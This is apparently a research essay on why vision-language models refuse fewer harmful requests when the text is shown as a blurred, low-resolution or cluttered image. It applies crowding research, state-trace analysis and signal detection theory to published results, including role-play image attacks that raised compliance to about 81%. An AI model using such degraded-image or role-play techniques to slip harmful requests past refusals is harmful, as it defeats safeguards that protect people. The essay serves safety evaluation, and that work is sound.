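A single word can affect people even when crowding prevents them from naming it. In a semantic priming experiment, people decide faster whether a string is a real word if they have just been shown a word with a related meaning. *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression* (Faivre, Berthet and Kouider, 2014) reviews two studies of Chinese words in which this effect persisted when the first word was crowded. In one, crowded words sped up responses about as much as visible words did. In the other, the effect was weaker, and people could identify the crowded words slightly better than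 chance, so some of the effect may have come from words they recognised.

Crowding may also slow the processing of a word's meaning. Chien, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Semantic Priming under Visual Crowding*, recorded magnetic signals from the brain. When the first word was shown in isolation, related and unrelated word pairs produced different activity 300 to 500 ms after the second word appeared. This difference came at 450 to 750 ms when the first word was crowded.

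Combining crowded words seems to be harder. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Does Temporal Integration Occur for Unrecognizable Words in Visual Crowding?*, used familiar four-word Chinese idioms. The first three words appeared one at a time, either isolated or crowded, followed by a clear fourth word that either completed the idiom or didn't fit it. People judged whether the fourth was a real word. They responded 88 ms faster to the right ending than to a wrong one after isolated words, but the difference was 2 ms after crowded words. In two further experiments, a brain response that normally grows when a word doesn't fit its context also did not differ between right and wrong endings after crowded words.

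A final experiment showed people crowded word pairs such as "not good", followed by a clear word such as "trust". People responded 12 ms faster when the adjective alone matched the clear word, but only 1 ms faster when the whole phrase did. They apparently processed the meaning of the single word but not that of the phrase.

The 12 ms effect only narrowly passed a lenient statistical test with 20 people, and the experiment had no uncrowded version to show that clear phrases would have worked. The crowded words also appeared one after another, so people had to hold each one in memory. Zhou and colleagues cite a masking experiment in which people combined hidden words that appeared together, but not words that appeared one after another. A request in an image presents all its words at once, so the idiom result is a weaker guide to models than it first appears.

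### The failed-combination hypothesis

A version of crowding for models would have words in place of strokes and the request in place of the letter. Extending crowding to this higher level isn't far-fetched, since *When periphery rules* (2024) notes that it affects everything from orientation and colour to letters, faces and words. But confusing a word with its neighbours is different from failing to combine words into a sentence.

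The hypothesis is that, over some range of clarity, a model recovers the words that make a request harmful but combines them into a harmful request less often than it does with sharp text, and refuses less often for that reason. Let *W* be the share of requests in which the model recovers all the decisive words, and *B* the share of those that it combines correctly. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the share of requests it understands is

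*C* = *W* × *B*

Misreading lowers *W*, whereas the failed-combination hypothesis requires *B* to fall while *W* stays high. Misreading is easy to mistake for failed combination because small reading errors accumulate. A model that reads each of three decisive words correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right in 94% of requests. If it paraphrases only 60% of all requests correctly, *B* is about 0.64, and failed combination accounts for most of the loss. If it paraphrases 94% correctly, misreading accounts for the whole loss. A researcher can estimate *B* directly from only the requests whose decisive words the model transcribed correctly.

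### What clutter should do

Blur and low contrast mainly make individual words harder to read. Tight spacing and neighbouring text could leave every word readable but make a model more likely to pair words incorrectly. If models refuse less often because they fail to combine the words correctly, crowding should reduce refusals more than blur or low contrast does at the same word accuracy.

The limited evidence points the other way. In Song and colleagues' tests, blur raised compliance to almost the same levels as low resolution did, although blurring doesn't move letters closer together. Compliance was far lower with interfering lines, the closest thing to clutter that they tested. These results are inconclusive, because the lines may have been too faint to matter or so heavy that the models couldn't read the text. Blur might also cause some crowding by spreading each letter into its neighbours.

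Pelli and colleagues' test can't settle the matter in its original form. A standard vision encoder cuts the whole image into patches of equal size, so a model has no counterpart to eccentricity. The nearest equivalent to a region that is too large would be a region of fixed size, perhaps the square that one image token covers (32 pixels wide in Qwen3-VL). Crowding would then begin at a fixed distance in pixels between letters, whatever their size. That distance could be larger than the square, because encoders also exchange information between patches. Reducing the resolution can't show whether letter size or spacing matters, because it shrinks both together.

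The rival accounts of crowding lead to different predictions about how nearby text affects a model's reading of the request. If models combine everything within a region, any text close to the request should interfere. If grouping matters, text should interfere less when it clearly belongs to something else, for example because it has a different colour. In people, flankers of a different colour tend to crowd a letter less.

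Song and colleagues' own explanation, that deciphering the text overloads the model, resembles what Pelli and colleagues call "temporal crowding" in people, which depends on time pressure rather than distance. Pelli and colleagues surveyed 29 papers on illusory conjunctions, in which people see an object made from parts of several real ones. Most of the results fitted the critical spacing of crowding. Nine papers reported the effect at wider spacings, and all nine had asked people to report many hard-to-see items from a single glimpse. If models are overloaded in a similar way, hard-to-read text should reduce refusals even when it is far from the request, whereas if the cause is more like spatial crowding, the text should have this effect only when it is nearby.

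The role-play scenarios can't separate these possibilities, because they add text to the image and provide a pretext for complying. Replacing them with harmless text of the same length and layout would remove the pretext while leaving the image equally crowded.

### What should happen to single words

A model should still be able to judge single words at clarity levels where it can no longer judge the whole request. It might report that an image mentions poison, for example, but be unable to tell who wants to do what with it. As clarity drops, the model should therefore continue to refuse requests with one telltale word after it has stopped refusing requests whose harm depends on how ordinary words fit together. A question about keeping a dog away from poison shares most of its words with one about getting a dog to eat it, so a model that could no longer tell how the words were connected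 would treat the two alike.

The same failure to combine words should also affect harmless requests. Ge's transcription experiment gives a rough idea of how much. The Qwen model recovered nearly all the words in rendered articles, and its accuracy on questions about them fell by only 4.4 points. Qwen3-VL-32B also transcribed nearly all the words in its images, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by 34.5 points. The comparison is loose because the models, images and tasks differ. Still, if combining words poorly were enough to raise compliance that much, it would probably lower accuracy on ordinary questions by more than 4.4 points.

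### Useful answers

A more serious difficulty is that a model can't usefully answer a request without combining the words in it, because the answer depends on both the action requested and its object. In the earlier worked example, harmful compliance was *C* × (1 − *R*), where *R* is the share of understood requests that the model refuses. If *B* falls, *C* falls with it, and so does harmful compliance unless *R* also drops. Failed combination alone should therefore lead to confused or irrelevant replies in place of refusals, not more harmful answers.

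At 120 DPI, Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 80.9% of the requests. If all those answers fitted the requests, the model must have combined the words correctly in at least 80.9% of cases, so failed combination can explain at most the remaining 19.1%. But the model may have improvised some of the harmful answers from the role-play and a few recognisable words. Those are the only harmful answers that failed combination could explain, and checking each answer against the original request would show how many there are.

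The hypothesis could still hold if models combine the parts of a request late instead of not at all. When models refuse, they usually do so in the first few words of a response. A model might start answering before it had put the request together, and finish doing so as it wrote. The delayed brain response to crowded words is a loose human parallel. If combination is late, some responses should begin helpfully and turn into refusals, and models should refuse more often when they have to work out the request before answering. Song and colleagues restored refusals by having models transcribe and assess the image first. That result fits late combination and overload equally well, and the instruction to assess the image may have helped by itself.

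Another possible explanation is that the model combines the words well enough to answer but not well enough to notice the harm. This would no longer be comparable to crowding, because the request would not be a jumble to the model. It would also require models to represent what a request asks for separately from whether it is harmful, and showing that takes evidence from inside the model.

### Text that people can read and models can't

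Models can also fail to read text that people can read. *Visible Yet Unreadable* tested this in 2025 with 100 four-character Chinese idioms and 100 eight-letter English words. The researchers cut the Chinese characters apart and joined pieces of different characters together, and printed the two halves of each English word on top of each other in different colours. Ten people read all of them correctly. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the idioms, with 5.2% correct, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, with about 20%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

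Explaining how the images were made helped some models a little, so confusion about the task wasn't the main problem. Some words were also harder for the models than others, in a way that people didn't notice. No model recognised "hardware", but they recognised "keyboard" in 55.6% of attempts. The researchers conclude that models lack people's expectations about how characters and words divide into parts. This is plausible, but they measured only the models' answers.

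The cut characters resemble crowding, since the model has to assign each piece to the right character. The overlaid words are closer to ordinary masking, in which one pattern covers another. The models failed to recover the words in both cases, so *W* fell and the results provide no evidence about *B*. The study included no harmful requests, but if one were presented in this form, most replies would come from models that couldn't read it.

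It also didn't vary spacing. Liang and colleagues varied it together with font and colour, but on harmless tasks. Song and colleagues measured harmful compliance, but didn't alter the letter spacing in their images. A direct test would keep the size and sharpness of the letters fixed, vary the gaps between them and the amount of harmless text nearby, and measure comprehension and refusal on the same requests. It would also need blurred versions with the same word accuracy as the tightly spaced ones. If refusals fell equally in both, poor legibility would be enough to explain the drop.

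## Whether two thresholds mean two processes

If a model can read a blurred request but doesn't refuse it, one might conclude that reading and refusing are separate processes and that blur disrupts only refusing. The argument has four premises:

- The comprehension and refusal thresholds are at different levels of clarity.
- The comprehension test measures the same information that the model uses to decide whether to refuse.
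- If a single source of information produced both responses, the two thresholds would be the same.
- Two sources of information mean two processes.

Researchers can test whether the thresholds differ by fitting both curves to data from the same requests. The other premises are harder to defend, and the claim that a single source would produce a single threshold is false.

### One source with two cut-offs

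Suppose students take an exam with a pass mark of 50 and a distinction mark of 70. As they study longer, the share who pass rises first and the share who earn a distinction rises later. The two curves have different thresholds even though each student has only one score. The share who pass without a distinction first rises and then falls.

A model could work the same way. Each image would give it some amount of evidence about the request, usually more when the image is clearer. The model would understand the request if the evidence exceeded a low cut-off, and refuse if it exceeded a higher one. It would comply when the evidence fell between the two.

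With the thresholds and slope from the earlier example (40 DPI, 80 DPI and 4 per octave), the evidence at 57 DPI exceeds the low cut-off for 88.1% of requests and the high one for 11.9%. The model complies with the 76.2% in between. At 20 and 160 DPI, it complies with about 2%. In the earlier example, refusing was a separate step that could fail on its own, and compliance peaked at 77.6%. Chance could easily produce a difference of 1.4 points even with the 770 requests that Song and colleagues used, so the hump in compliance isn't enough to tell which account is right.

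### The one-source model

Researchers who study masking have the same problem. A masked prime can affect people's key presses when they can hardly identify it, but faint awareness of the prime might explain both results. Schmidt describes a formal way to test this, which came out of joint work with Dirk Vorberg. It starts with two measures, *D* and *I*, each of which can depend on two sources of information:

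*D* = *D*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

*I* = *I*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

In a priming experiment, *D* is how well people identify the prime, *I* is the prime's effect on their response times, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are conscious and unconscious information. For a model, *D* could be the share of requests it understands and *I* the share it refuses. Then *s*₁ is the information about the request that it extracts from the image, and *s*₂ is anything else that affects its refusals.

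Schmidt and Vorberg assume that more information never lowers either measure on average, though it may leave one unchanged. In their null model, *s*₂ has no effect and *s*₁ alone drives both measures. Anyone who claims there is a second source has to find results the null model can't produce.

In a simple dissociation, one measure shows an effect while the other is at zero or at chance. If *I* is above zero and *D* isn't, we can conclude that *s*₂ is responsible only if *s*₁ is zero whenever *D* is. *D* must therefore be an exhaustive measure, one that rises with every increase in *s*₁, however small. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) divides exhaustiveness into two requirements. The measure has to cover all the relevant information, and it has to register every change in that information. Schmidt and Biafora consider the second requirement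 untenable for real tests of perception.

The same difficulty arises when a measure stays constant at a level other than zero, as Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024) explain in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*. This weakens the best case for a gap in Song and colleagues' data. Between 300 and 120 DPI, Qwen3-VL-32B's word accuracy barely changed while its compliance rose sharply, so comprehension appears to have held steady while refusals disappeared. But transcription accuracy has almost no room to rise above 99%, however much more evidence a sharper image supplies. Similarly, in the exam example, further study may still produce distinctions when nearly everyone already passes. The extra evidence could therefore affect refusal without affecting transcription. A measure that keeps changing after accuracy levels off, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct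 words, would help to test this.

A double dissociation, in which one manipulation moves the two measures in opposite directions, requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose that *D* rises and *I* falls. If *s*₁ alone drove both, the rise in *D* would mean that *s*₁ had increased, and the fall in *I* would mean that it had decreased. *s*₁ can't have done both, so the null model is false. The argument doesn't require zero performance or an exhaustive measure, and *s*₂ may affect the two measures in any way. The arrow experiment in which identification fell while priming rose is therefore stronger evidence than the one in which identification was at chance.

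A gap between thresholds most resembles what Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer call a sensitivity dissociation, in which one measure is clearly larger than the other. It is not a simple or double dissociation. The comparison requires both measures to be on the same scale and the smaller one to be at least as sensitive to the relevant information as the larger. Neither condition clearly holds for comprehension and refusal. The halfway points of their curves needn't correspond to equal amounts of evidence, just as it takes more study for half a class to earn distinctions than for half of it to pass.

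### Transcription and refusal as mismatched tasks

The formal argument also assumes that both measures concern the same property of the stimulus. Schmidt and Biafora use the term "critical feature" for the property that drives the response. When people respond to the colour of a target, the prime's colour affects their response times but its shape doesn't, so the researcher should test whether they saw the prime's colour. For refusals, the critical feature is whatever distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, but transcription tests whether the model recovers every word.

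Schmidt and colleagues describe almost the same mistake in their advice on priming experiments. In their example, two prime pictures appear briefly, one of which shows an animal. Participants then see two target pictures and indicate which one shows an animal. The matching test of awareness asks which prime picture showed the animal. Asking people to describe the prime pictures freely would be a mismatch. Transcribing a request resembles the free description, while classifying it as harmful or harmless resembles the matching test.

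The two tasks can be mismatched even when they use the same images. Schmidt gives an example from Neumann and Klotz's work with hidden squares and diamonds. The side the square was on affected people's key presses, but in the awareness test they only had to judge whether the pair of shapes was neutral, such as two diamonds. The correct answer was therefore the same for the two arrangements that had opposite effects on key presses. Asking a model for the topic of a request would have the same flaw, because a harmful request and a harmless one can share a topic.

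A mismatch can make the gap look too large if average transcription accuracy hides errors in the decisive words. It can also make the gap look too small, because a model might refuse because of the style of a role-play scenario before it can read the request. Schmidt and Biafora discuss a similar warning from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people in an experiment may use cues the researcher didn't intend. For example, they may tell a hidden square from a diamond by a flicker at one spot on the screen. A researcher could test whether a model is responding to the request or to the scenario by putting harmless requests in the same scenario and measuring how often the model refuses them.

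Comprehension may not be a single ability either. Schmidt and Biafora describe an experiment in which 24 trained observers reported what they saw when one shape masked another. As the delay between the shapes grew, the observers on average became worse at identifying the first shape, but when the two shapes differed, they more often saw one rotate into the other. A single quantity, awareness of the first shape, couldn't have driven both changes. So before attributing a gap between thresholds to refusal, a researcher should check whether transcription, paraphrase and classification of harm ever move in opposite directions.

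Analysing only the requests that a model transcribed perfectly does not ensure that it also read them correctly when it answered. Suppose a model reads the decisive word correctly 70% of the time, whatever the request, and its errors in separate conversations are independent. Among the requests it transcribed correctly, it will still misread the word 30% of the time when it answers. Transcribing each request several times would show which ones the model reads reliably. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer criticise a similar practice in human research, which is to keep only the trials where people report seeing nothing. They show that people may still be quite good at identifying the stimulus under the conditions those trials came from.

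### Why the compliance hump is not a double dissociation

As text goes from blurred to sharp, comprehension rises, and refusal apparently rises too. This isn't a double dissociation, because both move in the same direction, but it can look like one if a researcher plots compliance instead of refusal. Between 60 and 150 DPI, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcriptions improved while its compliance fell almost to zero. Schmidt and Biafora's definition of a double dissociation excludes this case because it requires higher values of both measures to indicate more evidence of the same thing. Compliance doesn't meet that requirement, since a model that recognises more harm should comply less.

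At lower resolutions, counting every non-harmful response as a refusal creates the same illusion. Between 30 and 60 DPI, Claude's share of non-harmful responses fell as its transcriptions improved, but many of the non-harmful responses at 30 DPI were presumably failures to read the text. If outright refusals also fell as the text became clearer, that real double dissociation would rule out a single source. But the drop might only mean that the model tends to refuse images it can't read, which wouldn't explain why it complies with requests it can read.

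The hump is compatible with a single source. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) shows that when only one quantity varies, a plot of one measure against another can still rise and then fall if one measure peaks at an intermediate value of that quantity. The paper's example is a mathematical model of how people sort objects that differ in two features. As the weight on one feature increases, the model's accuracy rises steadily on a task that depends only on that feature. On a task that depends equally on both features, accuracy peaks when the weights are equal. Compliance could similarly peak when the evidence usually falls between the two cut-offs.

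An experiment that varies only resolution may also be unable to distinguish one process from two. Each resolution gives one value for comprehension and one for refusal, and these pairs trace a single path as resolution increases. If both values rise along the whole path, one process could explain the results, even if lowering the resolution affects two. Testing for a second process requires varying at least one other factor.

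### Plotting refusal against comprehension

State-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in 1979, is one way to make that test. *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (Dunn, Kalish and Newell, 2014) explains its logic. The researcher plots two measures against each other, with one point for each condition. For models, comprehension could go on the horizontal axis and refusal on the vertical axis, and the conditions could be several kinds of degradation, each at several strengths. Clarity isn't on the plot, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how much blur is equivalent to a given resolution.

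If one source drives both comprehension and refusal, and more of it never lowers either, then conditions differ only in how much of it they provide. On a plot of refusal against comprehension, the points for all conditions should therefore fall on one curve that never falls, whichever kind of degradation produced them. If one condition gives higher comprehension but lower refusal than another, no such curve can pass through both points, and the one-source explanation fails. This pattern is a double dissociation, and the two conditions can involve different kinds of degradation.

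The numbers in the following table are invented. They illustrate an experiment in which a researcher shows a model the same 200 harmful requests under each condition and measures comprehension with a test that matches refusal as closely as possible. Each cell gives the percentage of requests understood, then the percentage refused.

| Degradation | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 95, 80 | 80, 50 | 60, 20 |
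| Blur | 90, 70 | 70, 35 | 50, 10 |
| Clutter | 90, 35 | 75, 15 | 55, 5 |

The six points for low resolution and blur, in order of increasing comprehension, have refusal rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 80%. Refusal rises at every step, so one curve fits all six, and a single source could explain them.

The clutter points fall below that curve. With mild clutter, the model understands 90% of requests and refuses 35%, while at moderately low resolution it understands 80% and refuses 50%. Clutter therefore gives 10 points more comprehension but 15 points less refusal. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, each difference is about three times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. A real analysis should test all the points together, because picking the most striking pair exaggerates the evidence.

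Comparing mild clutter with mild blur is inconclusive on its own. The model understands 90% of requests in both conditions but refuses only half as many with clutter. If true comprehension were slightly lower with clutter, a steep rising curve could pass through both points, but if it were slightly higher, no rising curve could. For this reason, Dunn and colleagues write that a dissociation in which one measure doesn't change "has no evidential value". Ashby and Bamber agree that state-trace analysis can test for double dissociations but not for single ones.

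### What one curve or several would mean

A single curve doesn't prove that there is only one source, because two variables that change in step can also produce one curve. If blur and low resolution both made text less legible and, to a corresponding degree, made the model less likely to refuse what it reads, their points would still fall on one curve. Dunn and colleagues suggest trying other manipulations, since such a coincidence is unlikely to hold for all of them. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, takes a related approach, reanalysing the same data with a different variable separating the curves.

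The choice of measures can also hide a second variable. In an extreme case, plotting the compliance rate against the non-compliance rate gives a straight line whatever happens inside the model, because the two always add up to 100%. Dunn and colleagues give a less obvious example from detection experiments, comparing the overall share of correct answers with a score that subtracts false alarms from correct detections. Both measures depend on the same difference, so plotting one against the other gives a single curve even when two underlying variables have changed.

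Several curves can mean that there is more than one source, or that one of the measures sometimes falls as evidence increases. If a model refuses unreadable images as a precaution, for example, refusals may fall as the text becomes legible and rise again as the harm becomes clear. Ashby and Bamber point out that one varying quantity would still produce a single curve in this case, though the curve would not rise throughout. With only a few points, however, a bent curve is hard to tell from two separate ones. Recording the reason for each refusal would help, because researchers could then analyse harm-based refusals separately.

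Mixing different groups can also make one curve look like two. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a memory task impaired people's learning of one kind of category but hardly affected another, which seemed to show two learning systems. When they tested this finding, one curve fitted the results once they excluded people who had learned nothing. Those people were unevenly divided between the two kinds of category, so including them made the results look more like two curves. The equivalent for a model is a request it answers at any clarity. If the blurred set contained more such requests than the low-resolution set, its points would be lower for that reason alone. Using the same requests in every condition avoids this. Each model also needs its own plot, since models differ in how often they comply with sharp requests.

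Even clear evidence of a second source wouldn't establish a second process. Ashby and Bamber note that a single varying quantity could belong to a model with one system, two or 27. Dunn and colleagues defend state-trace analysis against Ashby's earlier criticism, but they accept that no statistical method can count systems, because researchers don't agree on what a system is. In the invented example, clutter might disrupt a process that checks for harm, or it might disrupt an aspect of reading that the comprehension test misses, such as working out which words belong together.

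Refusals depend on more than legibility, since Li and colleagues changed how often models refused equally clear text just by changing the typed question beside it. It is still unknown whether degrading an image affects this other influence on refusal or only makes the request harder to read.

### What the published results leave out

Song and colleagues created many of the conditions that a state-trace plot would need. Besides nine resolutions, they planned eight levels of blur and five levels each of noise, distortion, interfering lines, pixel blocks and partial covering, for a total of 42 conditions. But they report both compliance and transcription accuracy only for resolution, so the other kinds of degradation can't contribute even one point to the plot. A proper test would need four further sets of results:

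- comprehension scores for every kind and strength of degradation, preferably from a test of whether the model recognises the harm;
- separate counts of refusals, answers and failures to read;
- the same measurements for matched harmless requests;
- results for individual requests, so that researchers can calculate the uncertainty of both measures together.

Two of the study's other experiments come closer to testing for a second source. In one, the researchers padded low-resolution images until they took up as many tokens as sharp ones. Compliance changed little, from 47.1% to 42.1% for Doubao and from 67.4% to 69.4% for Qwen3-VL. A single source would produce this result if the padding left the text equally legible, but the paper gives no transcription scores for the padded images.

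In the other experiment, the researchers instructed models to transcribe the text and judge whether it was harmful before responding. Qwen3-VL's compliance with low-resolution requests fell from 67.4% to about 4%, although the images hadn't changed. The instruction may have improved comprehension as well as refusal, because it also improved the models' answers to questions about 300 harmless documents. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers match the correct text, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.39 to 0.55, Doubao's from 0.35 to 0.48 and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36. If the models also read the harmful requests better, comprehension and refusal rose together, and a single source could explain both. Comparing comprehension scores for the same harmful images with and without the instruction would show whether the models read them better.

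## Whether models lose sight of harm or demand more evidence of it

A model that reads a blurred request correctly could still refuse it less often, either because it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or because it tells them apart as well as before but needs more evidence of harm before it refuses. Both changes lower the refusal rate for harmful requests, so to tell which one occurred, a researcher also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

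### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average, but some harmless requests give more than some harmful ones. The model refuses when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. An observer can move the cut-off when the consequences of mistakes change, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for people reporting whether they saw something.

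Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, *c*, are then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Sensitivity is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher *c* means the model refuses less.

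Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, so that d′ is 2 and *c* is 0. Its refusal rate for harmful requests would fall to 50% if it raised its cut-off by one standard deviation, or if harmful requests looked one standard deviation less harmful. In the first case, it would refuse 2% of harmless requests, d′ would stay at 2, and *c* would rise to 1. In the second, it would still refuse 16% of harmless requests, and d′ would fall to 1.

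In the second case *c* also rises, to 0.5, because the midpoint moves while the cut-off stays the same. A higher *c* therefore doesn't by itself show that a model demands more evidence. The two cases can be distinguished by the distance from the average harmless request to the cut-off, which is −*z*(*F*), or *c* + d′/2. This distance stays at 1 when harm becomes harder to see and rises to 2 when the model raises its cut-off.

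Studies of people have the same ambiguity. *Does sadness impair color perception?* criticises an experiment in which researchers took a drop in accuracy as evidence that sad people see blue and yellow less well. The sad participants might only have become less inclined to press the blue or yellow button.

Two models can also have almost the same d′ and behave very differently. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had d′ values of 3.29 and 3.25, but Llama predicted refusal far too often (*c* was −0.86, against 0.33 for Claude). Llama's predictions were right 80.0% of the time, and Claude's were right 95.7% of the time.

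### What a blank image does to refusals

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of refusal in 17 open models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They gave the models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, all typed, each both alone and with a plain white image. They tested five of the models both with and without reasoning before answering, which made 22 settings in total. They use "refusal threshold" to mean the criterion, *c*, rather than a level of clarity.

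The blank image clearly shifted the criterion *c* in 17 of the 22 settings, making the models stricter in 10 and looser in 7. It clearly changed the refusal rates for both kinds of request in 14 settings, and the two rates always moved in the same direction. Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3. It changed less than the criterion in 16 settings. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of the responses, and 16 of the 17 shifts in *c* remained clear under a stricter statistical test.

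The blank image had opposite effects on even closely related models. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 50.3% to 77.6% in the Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B and fell from 50.8% to 27.8% in the Thinking edition. Zhang and colleagues don't know why. A photograph usually had about the same effect as the blank image. In 11 of the 15 settings where they could make the comparison, neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift.

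The Instruct edition's results also show how much a study can miss by using only harmful requests. The model already refused 96.9% of these, which left little room for an increase, so the rise to 98.5% looks like almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that an image with no content can change refusal rates by up to 34 percentage points. They say their results refute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image", but the text can still matter more. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the model with the 34-point change, refusal rates for harmful and harmless typed requests differed by 50 points. Li and colleagues' direct harmful requests were also poorly suited to detecting shifts caused by the image, since half of their ten models refused more than 90% of them in every condition.

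The blank image has no text, so these results concern the effect of adding an image, not of blurring it. They still matter for studies of clarity because shrinking an image can also reduce its number of tokens. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL without reasoning, *c* rose by 0.74 with a blank image of 254 tokens and by 1.22 with one of 4,017 tokens. Lower resolution could therefore change a model's criterion even if the text stayed equally legible. This is probably not the main cause of the effect Song and colleagues found, since padding low-resolution images to their full token count barely changed compliance. Testing blank images of every size would show how much the token count contributes.

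### Two models worked by hand

LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean and Pixtral-12B both refused about half as many harmful requests when the blank image was present. The table gives their refusal rates and the values calculated from them.

| Model and input | *H* | *z*(*H*) | *F* | *z*(*F*) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, text only | 61.8% | 0.30 | 20.9% | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA, blank image | 29.3% | −0.54 | 4.8% | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
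| Pixtral, text only | 48.2% | −0.05 | 3.6% | −1.80 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| Pixtral, blank image | 23.8% | −0.71 | 4.2% | −1.73 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

For LLaVA with text only, d′ is 0.30 − (−0.81) = 1.11, and *c* is −½ × (0.30 − 0.81), or about 0.25. Adding the blank image raises *c* by 0.85 and hardly changes d′, so LLaVA separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as before but refuses fewer of both. A loss of sensitivity alone couldn't have produced this result. If *c* had stayed at 0.25 and d′ had fallen to zero, LLaVA would have refused 40% of each kind, well above the 29.3% of harmful requests it actually refused.

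Pixtral's d′ is 0.74 lower with a blank image than with text only (0.75 from the unrounded counts). Its *c* is 0.30 higher, but mostly because the midpoint between the average harmless and harmful requests, from which *c* is measured, moved. The distance from the average harmless request to the cut-off is 1.80 with text only and 1.73 with the blank image, so Pixtral doesn't seem to require more evidence of harm before refusing. If it had only raised its cut-off enough to explain the drop in harmful refusals, it would have refused about 9 of the 1,319 harmless requests, but it refused about 55.

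Pixtral's result is surprising because a white image can't make typed words harder to read. Pixtral's d′ fell by only 0.18 when the image was a photograph instead. Sensitivity can evidently drop even when the text is just as legible, so a lower d′ for blurred requests wouldn't prove that the model had misread them.

### System prompts and the criterion

If a model's surroundings can shift its criterion, its instructions might too. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested this with typed requests on 13 models by varying the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. They wrote eight types of prompt, including ones that told the model to answer directly, to refuse dangerous requests or to ask about unclear requests. Each type had three versions, ranging from vague instructions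 to detailed rules for uncertain cases.

The type of prompt affected *c* much more than d′, explaining 29% of the variation in *c* and 8% of the variation in d′ left after accounting for the other factors. Average *c* fell from 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in every model. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, this drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The drop is less than a third of the shift that the blank image caused in LLaVA.

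Prompts that specified more precisely when to refuse also made the models refuse more, but did not reliably make them better at identifying harmful requests. Average *c* fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

These numbers depend on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth grouped clarifying questions and safe partial help with full answers. A prompt that turned refusals into clarifying questions would therefore raise *c*, even if the model gave no more harmful answers. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses, so this could matter. The automated labels are also uncertain, since a human checker agreed with them on only 69% of 105 responses.

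The finding is much better supported for the ten open models than for the three most capable models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those three were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others. If 15 of 30 requests were harmful, one missed refusal would lower an otherwise perfect model's d′ from 3.7 to 3.2, after the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100%.

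In Song and colleagues' experiment, telling models to transcribe and assess a blurred image before responding greatly reduced harmful compliance. Given the effect of system prompts, the instruction to assess the image may have worked mainly by lowering the models' threshold for refusing (*c*). To show that it also improved their judgment of harm, the experiment would need to include harmless requests that the models sometimes refuse.

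### The slope and crossing point of a curve

The calculations of *H* and *F* so far class every request as either harmful or harmless. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses graded evidence to measure sensitivity and criterion. Each question in its test, FlipAct, describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one.

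Dong and colleagues plotted how often each of 44 open models answered "Yes" at each score and fitted a logistic curve, using the score in place of clarity. The slope, *a*, corresponds to d′, because a steep curve means the model's answers depend strongly on the evidence. The crossing point, *τ*, is the score at which the model answers "Yes" half the time. It corresponds to *c*, because a model that answers "Yes" less readily reaches that point at a higher score.

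The correspondence between *τ* and *c* is looser than it looks. Dong and colleagues found that the crossing point follows the criterion divided by sensitivity almost exactly:

*τ* ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × *c* ÷ d′

If *c* is 0.5 and d′ is 2, the crossing point is about 0.7. Halving d′ while keeping *c* the same moves it to about 1.5. A shift in the crossing point therefore shows a change in criterion only if the slope hasn't changed. In 9 of the 21 models whose crossing points were considered well determined, the share of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so the crossing point comes from the fitted curve and not from the data.

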